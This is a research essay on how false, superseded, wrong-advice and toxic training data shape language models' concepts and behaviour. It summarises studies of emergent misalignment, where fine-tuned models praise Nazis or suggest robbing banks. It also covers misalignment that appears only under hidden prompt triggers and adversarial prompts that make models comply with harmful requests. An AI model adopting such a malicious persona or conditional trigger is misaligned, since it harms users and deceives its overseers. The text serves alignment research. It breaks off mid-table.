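### Could a model trained on the physics of 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of what a model can learn from superseded science. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence.

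Success would also support the view that a model can learn good concepts from texts with false conclusions. In 1911 most physicists still accepted Newton's theory of gravity. To replace it, the model would have to learn what gravity, acceleration and inertia are from authors who were wrong about how gravity works. But the texts of 1911 also included correct ideas, among them special relativity and Einstein's argument that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A cutoff of 1905 is more demanding. *GPT-1905* describes a 3.29-billion-parameter model whose training text, all from before that year, covers Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity.

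Failure would show much less, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 had sound concepts of force and motion but did not discover general relativity, and because today's historical models are small. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at the test, Machina Mirabilis, and suggests that researchers could instead invent artificial worlds with hidden laws. This would make it easier to control which false theories the model reads about.

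A modern model can't take the 1911 test, even if the experimenters disguise the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, in the way that Einstein reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. The five cases included relativity, Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals and two invented controls. The model was right in 87% of trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48% when the researchers replaced them (guessing would give 50%). It still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$.

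For quasicrystals, accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the names were removed. The percentages are rough because there were only five cases, each repeated 12 times. But they suggest that the model had learned how famous disputes are described and could not work out from the arguments which side was right. Its correct answers about the history of science are therefore weak evidence that it could judge a new dispute.

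### How models choose between conflicting documents

A contrarian paper and its opponents make incompatible claims, and a model has to give each some probability. That probability depends heavily on how common each claim is in the training text. In the continued pretraining experiment by Churina and colleagues, the models gave the false answers more often as the share of false text rose. This effect makes a model less likely to accept an isolated crank's claim, but also less likely to accept a correct claim that few people make, such as Shechtman's in 1985 that quasicrystals exist.

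Style also matters, though less. For *Formality is Favored*, Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them, with differences in details such as birthplace and employer. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model LLaMA2-7B on five texts for each version. The model gave the version written in newspaper style a higher probability than the one written like a novel in 64% of comparisons. It also favored newspaper style over social media style in 61% of comparisons, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 60%. It favored newspaper style and scientific reports equally. The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the test sentences were themselves written like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style.

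To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers and put a newspaper's name at the start of some biographies. For some people, nine neutral texts agreed with the first group for every one that agreed with the second. For others, the model saw only one text from each group, but it still tended to prefer the first group's version. It had learned to favour those newspapers from the first set of people and applied that preference to the second.

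The model learned this even when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The same method also changed which style the model preferred. Its preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when neutral texts supported both equally, and reversed when they supported novels nine to one.

By this standard, a source is reliable if it agrees with most other texts. This works for a retracted paper that many later papers contradict, but contrarian authors fail it by definition. If the model has learned to discount them because they are usually wrong, it will also discount the occasional one who is right. A retracted paper that nobody has yet contradicted can look reliable, because it shares its style and often its journal with mostly sound work.

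Models behave less consistently when the conflicting documents are in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could outweigh an institutional source. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that information about which source was more recent influenced most models more than information about which was more reliable. Favouring recent text helps with superseded science, but a contrarian paper may be the newest document on its subject whether or not it is right. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, Llama models favoured whichever source came first, GPT-4o often favoured the last, and no model consistently favoured the correct one.

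### Learning to trust a source during training

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's track record changes how much a model learns from that source's later statements. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model, in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". Some training examples were definitions that matched an alias with a person, and others were questions and answers about the alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers. For example, if a definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. The answers contradicted definitions with the unreliable tag.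 Definitions and answers were separate documents, so the model could learn which tag to trust only by connecting them.

The second stage contained definitions of new aliases but no questions or answers. The model then answered questions about the new people more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had therefore learned more from new statements with the reliable tag because earlier statements with that tag had been useful.

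In another version, the tags were correct only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false definitions. If pretraining works the same way, a model may learn a false result from a respected journal more readily than a correct result from an obscure website.

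The effect has an exception that Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain. On direct questions about names, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

It's not clear how the tag affects learning. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations while it answered questions, to test whether the activations still contained the tag from the definition. In the standard format, where the tag came first, the probes failed. The tag therefore seems to have affected how much the model learned from a statement, and the model probably didn't store each claim with a source label to consult later. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with invented agents, by contrast, a model kept several speakers' answers and chose between them. When the tag came after the alias instead of before it, the probes could recover the tag, so its effect on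 learning may depend on word order.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes the model so that a training step on a reliable definition also improves its answers to related questions. They measured the direction in which each example would change the parameters. The directions for definitions and their matching questions were indeed more similar under the reliable tag than under the unreliable one, but the cause of the difference is uncertain.

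Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning. The researchers reproduced a weak effect in a tiny network trained from scratch on artificial questions about lists of numbers. In the main experiment, the effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, partly because the task requires knowledge about famous people. The researchers did not test real pretraining data. They also warn that popular conspiracy theories or misconceptions could appear reliable to a model if enough other text seems to support them.

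### Source and date tags in pretraining

Since models can learn what a tag means, a developer could mark every document with its source or date. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested adding each page's web address to the start of its text. The addresses were left out of the final part of pretraining so that the finished model would work without them. The method made pretraining faster and improved performance on later tasks. Putting a suitable address in the prompt could also steer the model's output.

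Scrambled addresses that only showed which pages came from the same site helped about as much, so the addresses mainly served to group documents by source. This grouping could help a model learn that a certain site is usually wrong, but the model would have to learn that from the site's contents, as the models of Li and colleagues did.

Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose texts had known hidden properties. Models trained with tags were worse than those trained without them at inferring these properties from a short prompt, and did better only when the prompt was long enough. This is probably because a model that always sees a label can rely on it instead of learning to infer the same information from the text. If a developer labels all phlogiston papers "superseded", the model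 may become worse at recognising an unlabelled one.

None of these studies tested whether a tag stops a model from endorsing the false claims in the tagged documents. Li and colleagues used volume numbers, which resemble dates, but they used them in fine-tuning, and the numbers mattered only because texts numbered in one range agreed with more of the other texts. The experiments with invented documents give some reason to doubt that a tag would work, because the assistants learned most of the false claims even when every document began with a warning. But unlike a model pretrained with consistent labels, those assistants had no chance to learn from thousands of other documents that such warnings are accurate.

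### The same model with and without a refuted literature

To find out how retracted or superseded papers affect a model, someone would have to pretrain it twice, with and without the papers, and keep everything else the same. None of the experiments above does this. Talkie and its modern twin differ in nearly all their training text. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false text, but they started from a pretrained model and taught it isolated facts instead of a body of research.

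*SciTBERT* (2026) makes a closer comparison possible. It describes 13 language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web text that existed by the end of its year. One could compare the last model from before a retraction with the first one from after it. But the later model would also have been trained on thousands of other new papers, and these models fill in missing words rather than write answers.

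A better experiment would start from one refuted claim and collect the original papers, the later papers that relied on them, and the criticism. The developers would then pretrain at least four models:

| Model | Text about the refuted claim |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Uncorrected | The original papers and those that relied on them |
| Corrected | The same papers, plus retraction notices and criticism |
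| Labelled | The same papers, each with a source or date tag |

To keep the corpora the same size, they would fill the gaps with sound papers from the same field. They would also train each version from several random starting points, since two models can differ by chance.

The tests proposed for the falling bodies would work here too. For the retracted superconductivity paper, the experimenters could ask a model whether the material superconducts near room temperature, and then what would follow if it did or did not. To test the concept, they could ask whether a current in a superconducting ring needs a battery to keep flowing. As with the question about the two carts, the answer is the same whether or not the paper's claim is true. A difference between the uncorrected and corrected models would show how much a model can learn from a refutation in another document.

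Removing a literature completely from a training corpus is hard, because news reports, textbooks and forum posts repeat its claims. The effect of a few papers might also be too small to detect in a corpus of billions of tokens. Adding extra copies of the papers would make the effect easier to detect, but would also make their claims look more widely accepted than they were.

The results could differ between the three kinds of writing. Superseded papers might improve a model's concepts, because they contain careful observations that modern textbooks leave out. A retracted paper with invented data has no such observations, though it may still use its terms correctly. For contrarian writing, developers could train on text written before 1986, with and without the papers on quasicrystals. Removing those papers would bring the corpus closer to the consensus of the time, but would also remove the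 one true claim about the alloy they describe.

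## From wrong advice to a changed character

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on outdated bird names, and it began to answer like someone with old-fashioned opinions on other subjects too. Training on wrong advice can have a similar effect. A model that learns to give false answers about car repair might lose its understanding of cars, or it might keep that understanding and still state falsehoods. It might also become more like the sort of person who gives such answers.

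### Wrong answers about cars, bad advice about money

A model shows *emergent misalignment* when fine-tuning it on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too. Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary wrong answers do the same. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong answers had more technical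 detail and less obvious errors. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grader counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Models trained on any of the sets of wrong answers gave misaligned responses at a substantial rate, while models trained on the correct answers didn't. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. About ten of the 44 test prompts concern health, so the test was partly related to the health model's training, but it was unrelated to the training of the car and mathematics models.

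Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain some of this difference. Wang and colleagues resampled incoherent replies, which were more common from models trained on obviously wrong answers, and the grader counted absurd or satirical replies as incoherent.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version, so the misalignment was not simply a loss of learned refusals.

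A model instructed to be wrong had written the answers, so the misalignment might still have come from their wording. To rule this out, the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only scores for its own attempts, and it still became misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT".

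The purpose behind an answer also matters. Betley and colleagues included a control in which users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. An honest assistant could have written the code in these conversations, and models trained on them seemed well behaved on the usual questions.

### How researchers found a "toxic persona"

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

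$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, but at most 64 could be active on any one token. They trained it on the base model's activations as the model processed pretraining documents.

They then ran the assistant on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original GPT-4o along each of the top 1,000 features to see which made it misaligned, and found ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

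The strongest feature was tenth in the ranking. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs, on prompts that tell an assistant to play a character without limits. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned replies in the voice of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The increase in the feature's activation also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

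Several of the other features concerned sarcasm and satire. Training on obviously wrong answers tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong ones activated a feature for understatement. If the model was adopting a character, the character depended on how the answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning can make wrong answers more probable by strengthening a character who would give them, but this also strengthens the character's other habits. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not get more facts wrong, so the character can change without the model's factual conclusions changing.

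The change of personality seems to be incomplete. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from that data (an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data). Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern on average, although the results varied widely between models. Putting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into a program that returns the advice, also cut misalignment by about half.

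Li and colleagues take this as a refutation of the persona account, but it counts only against the version in which a single evil character takes over everywhere. A model that tracks speakers should be able to produce a character that appears in some contexts and not in others.

### Does the model still know the right answer?

A changed character is easiest to tell from a damaged concept if the model can still recognise the truth. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowingly Wrong*, using answers that contained nothing harmful. They had models answer questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports wrongly, then rewrite the answers to be more and more wrong. One answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the most extreme.

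Researchers fine-tuned the assistant Qwen3.6-27B on answers at five levels of wrongness. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. The fine-tuned models wrote the kind of wrong answers they had been trained on, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave true answers a higher probability than false ones. However, a truth probe had more trouble separating the trained kind of falsehood from the truth.

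In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model one false news event at a time, using two sets of answers written by a model. For the first set, they told the writing model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave it a detailed story in which the event had really happened. They removed these prompts before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained on the first set, those whose activations still favoured the truth more strongly were more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one event that didn't fit).

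Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what a model states and what it represents as true. We would expect much the same result if the model were inferring what kind of person wrote the training answers. It would take the writer for a liar if the answers were plainly false by its own knowledge, but for someone misinformed if they described a consistent but mistaken world. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned models' activations had moved furthest along directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. Both explanations require the model to have kept the knowledge that the training answers contradict.

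However, the new character is more than an act. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared a Llama assistant fine-tuned to speak as historical figures with one that became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. On a scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1, training on the historical roles raised the scores of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. Training on the medical advice raised the scores of statements that denied atrocities or praised their perpetrators by 0.28, although the advice never mentioned these subjects. When challenged, the misaligned model defended 56% of the false claims tested, compared with 14% for the model in a historical role. The misaligned model also reasoned from the false claims 82% of the time.

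By the definition used here, the misaligned model endorsed some of these claims, so its conclusions changed along with its character. But its judgments of neutral and ordinary factual statements hardly changed, so the damage was not general. A model can also deny that an atrocity happened without having a worse concept of an atrocity.

### What a quick recovery shows

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. They give the number of examples in this training as 120 in one place and 200 in another. After 35 steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

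So few examples can't have taught the model why robbing banks is wrong, what an assistant is for, or anything else it needed to answer the 44 prompts well. The health advice didn't cover most of these subjects. The model must have kept the relevant concepts and only had to stop answering as the wrong sort of speaker. This is stronger evidence that concepts survived than the recovery of the models Misra and colleagues trained on corrupted solutions, because that recovery took 40,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

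The argument covers only what the prompts tested. Nobody checked whether the model could still explain what makes code insecure, or apply that explanation to a new program. The model retrained on the health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code, so the character and the narrow behaviour can change separately. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar separation in the other direction, since its models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned.

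Recovery can also be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. GPT-4o then passed the usual tests, but when a prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the insecure code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version of the insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

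The remaining malicious answers don't weaken the case that the model's concepts are intact, because a model that answers well in one format and maliciously in another has the knowledge to answer well. But the benign examples may have taught the model when to use the bad character instead of removing that character.

### How much wrong advice, and which examples?

Real data sets mix good answers with bad. Wang and colleagues varied the proportions while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data to have even a mild effect. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the models still passed every test.

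Dilution can hide the effect as well as reduce it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the Python-string prompt, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The models had learned to use features of the text to determine when to give malicious answers, much as Andreas's network learned to recognise anonymous authors.

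Some wrong answers also matter more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated the influence of each training example $z$ with the formula

$$I(z)=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $\phi$ measures how strongly the model favours misaligned answers, $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $\nabla$ gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises each of them fastest. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the total loss curves in different directions. The score is positive if training on the example makes misaligned answers more likely.

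They tested the influence scores by removing examples and retraining the model. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. About 5% of the data was enough to produce the full effect.

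Influential answers were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of their influence. The ranking of answers by influence also depended on the model, and scores from one model worked less well for filtering another's data. This may be because the effect depends partly on what a particular model already knows, but Paulo and colleagues didn't test that.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) had earlier scored training examples by their effect on a direction for a trait such as "evil". It used four data sets, one of them school mathematics with mistakes, and half the examples in each were sound. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in all four. Such methods may work less well on ordinary data. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites a study of OLMo 3's fine-tuning documents in which, for six of seven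 behaviours, removing the top-ranked documents did no better than removing random ones.

### The assistant's voice and other people's text

In nearly all of these experiments, the model learned to give the wrong answers as the assistant. Pretraining text comes from millions of authors, and a model can attribute a wrong answer to the person who wrote it.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a model has to judge whether a speaker is honest or malicious, and a malicious speaker is $r$ times as likely as an honest one to give a certain kind of wrong answer. After $n$ such answers from the same speaker,

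$$\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})}=\text{prior odds}\times r^{\,n}.$$

If the prior odds of malice are one to a million and $r=10$, six wrong answers make the two equally likely, and nine make malice a thousand times as likely. Fine-tuning supplies 6,000 answers from one speaker. If 6,000 different people each give one wrong answer in a pretraining corpus, the odds for each of them rise only to one to 100,000, and the assistant isn't among them. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, and a model could also learn that people in general are less honest than it assumed. But the same number of wrong answers can be much weaker evidence about any one speaker when they come from many people.

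Text written by people has had a weaker effect, even in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from public code and on bad human answers to mathematics questions. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but they were also incoherent, as were models trained on good human answers. With incoherent models excluded, misalignment fell below 1%. The toxic persona feature was not very active. One difference is that the people who wrote this text were mostly making honest mistakes, whereas GPT-4o had written its wrong answers on purpose.

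*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on pretraining. The researchers found similar persona features in four openly available models, then searched a million web pages for the text that activated those features most. The pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political writing. The models' real pretraining data is not public, so these pages are only a substitute for it.

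The researchers then turned some of the pages into answers to matching questions and fine-tuned the models on them. Gemma 3 27B's highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of its answers were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate was 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. New answers based on random pages produced a rate of 4.0%, so both the subject matter and the form contributed. Ordinary wrong medical advice had produced a rate of 35%.

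This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant's voice. Both versions presented the text as an assistant's answers, but only one was worded the way an assistant would write. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the format or the phrasing was decisive. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning gives the assistant a character already learned in pretraining, rather than creating a new one. Consistent with this, training on the raw pages strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, without reliably making the assistant misaligned.

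Two studies that did vary pretraining suggest a similar split between what pretraining and fine-tuning contribute. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks, each with a normal and a "misaligned" version, and varied the proportions of the two. For an easy task, the share of misaligned examples had little effect on how widely misalignment spread after later fine-tuning. For a hard task, the spread depended on whether pretraining had included enough misaligned examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what the pretraining text said about AI, and narrow fine-tuning made all four models misaligned regardless of that text.

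The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that bad car advice on a forum will make a future assistant malicious. It gives more reason to worry about wrong answers that already look like an assistant's, such as chatbot transcripts posted online. A developer could test this difference by pretraining three models on the same corpus, adding wrong car advice to the first as forum posts by many authors, to the second as conversations with a single AI assistant, and not at all to the third. All three would then have the same post-training. If the effect depends on the wrong advice being in an assistant's voice, only the second model should give worse advice about money. The developer should also ask the questions in the style of a car forum, because the first model may have learned a character that appears only in that setting.

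## Toxic text and the concept of toxicity

Besides wrong advice, developers try to keep toxic text out of a corpus, meaning text that is insulting, obscene, hateful or threatening. Whether text is toxic doesn't depend on whether it is true (an insult can be accurate), so experiments with toxic text can't show directly what false reasoning does to a model. But they provide the most direct evidence from pretraining on real text that bad material can sharpen a model's concept while making its default output worse.

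### Filtering out toxic documents

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing different amounts of toxic material. They scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums. The mildest filter removed documents that scored above 0.95, about 2% of the text, and the strictest removed those above 0.3, about 39%.

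Stricter toxicity filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of the text, produced the models that identified toxic text best. The smaller corpus can't fully explain the lost ability, because the inverse filter also removed text, and a separate filter for low-quality documents improved identification even when it removed more than half of the corpus.

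### Entangled features

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed an explanation based on how networks store concepts. If a network represents more features of a text, such as its language or its hostility, than its activations have dimensions, the directions for these features can't all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as

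$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. Entanglement is zero if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and one if it lies along the same line as another. Three features in a plane have an entanglement of 0.5 each when they are spread as evenly as possible. Alternatively, two of them could share a line, which leaves the third free to be at right angles to both.

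When two concepts are entangled, steering a model away from one also affects the other. If the directions for toxicity and informal style have a cosine similarity of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from informal style. The model may become polite but also stilted.

To find out what determines entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers from scratch on sequences from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own order. This gave 12 features, but the activations had only four dimensions. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

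$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}},$$

which is 0.43 here. In practice, the common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. When one generator supplied very little of the data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average.

Toxicity might be one of these rare features in a filtered corpus. Li and colleagues tested whether toxicity became easier to detect and steer away from when the corpus contained more toxic text. They did not calculate its entanglement in a full-sized model, which would require knowing the other features.

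### Pretraining on 4chan

The researchers pretrained a series of Olmo-1B models, which have about a billion parameters, from scratch. Every model received the same amount of clean web text from a filtered collection called C4, so no model could get worse at ordinary language just from seeing less of it. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that toxic text made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the training data. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models at each percentage.

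The 4chan text had little effect on general ability. With the number of training tokens held equal, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% with 20% toxic text. These scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the test might miss some damage. With four examples in the prompt, the models got steadily better at identifying whether a statement was toxic as the share of 4chan text increased.

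Li and colleagues probed the models' attention heads using ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups that people had rated for toxicity. They fitted a separate probe to each of the 384 heads and tested it on new statements. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matter most for steering.

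A gain of about one point is small, and the probes tested only whether a model could tell toxic statements from harmless ones. A concept of toxicity should also support inferences, such as predicting how the target of a remark will react or recognising that a news report can quote a slur without insulting anyone. No one tested these models on such inferences.

### More toxic by default, less toxic after steering

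The effect on what the models wrote was much larger. Li and colleagues had them continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text, and scored the results with Perspective API. They then tried to make the models less toxic by prompting them for respectful text and by steering, which shifted the activations of the 30 heads that best detected toxicity. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

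In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
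| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one on both tests before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost far less general ability.

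With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text increased from 0 to 10% and then rose again, although it stayed below that of the clean model. Without steering, toxicity rose as the share increased from 0 to 20%. The best share for DPO was 10% on one test and 15% on the other. Li and colleagues don't explain why more 4chan text eventually stops helping, but perhaps the model's concept of toxicity stops improving while its tendency to write toxic text continues to grow. Li and colleagues expect the best share to depend on model and corpus size, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

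The advantage can't depend entirely on steering, since a simple prompt and DPO also produced it, though it was slight after supervised fine-tuning. All the treatments also have to stay in place. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the prompt or the steering, and then gets a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the corpus. When the researchers searched for adversarial prompts to make the unsteered models comply with harmful requests, they succeeded 82% of the time with the 4chan model and 80% with the clean one. Strong steering reduced these rates to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one.

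The results support the practical benefit more strongly than the entanglement explanation. Strong steering increased the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28, although we might expect less collateral damage in the 4chan model if its toxicity direction overlapped less with other features. The same nominal strength may not push both models equally far, so it's fairer to compare them at a similar loss. In that comparison, the 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen, but its advantage on RealToxicityPrompts disappears under strong steering, where it scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88.

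The model might also have learned to recognise 4chan rather than toxicity. Nearly all its toxic text came from that one forum, which has a distinctive style, and a model that tracks speakers could learn to represent the forum's users as a type. Steering would then move the model away from how those users write. ToxiGen's statements did not come from 4chan, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A better control would add harmless posts from a similar forum, and a second study did something close to that.

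### Learning to read toxic text without learning to write it

Next-token prediction trains a model to produce every token that it reads. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separated these two effects with a method called SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier first gives each token $i$ a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 otherwise. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the token after reading everything before it, the loss is

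$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i\big[(1-l_i)\log p_i+l_i f_i\big].$$

For low-risk tokens this is the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens, $f_i$ replaces $\log p_i$. Wang and colleagues tried two versions of $f_i$. The masked version sets $f_i=0$, which is the loss masking that Ye and colleagues applied to errors in word problems. The unlikelihood version sets $f_i=\log(1-p_i)$, so the loss rises when the model makes the token more probable.

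Take the sentence "Ann called Bob an idiot and later apologised", treat each word as a token, and suppose that only "idiot" is high-risk. With invented probabilities, the losses are:

| Token | Label | Probability | Ordinary loss | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| called | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
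| an | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
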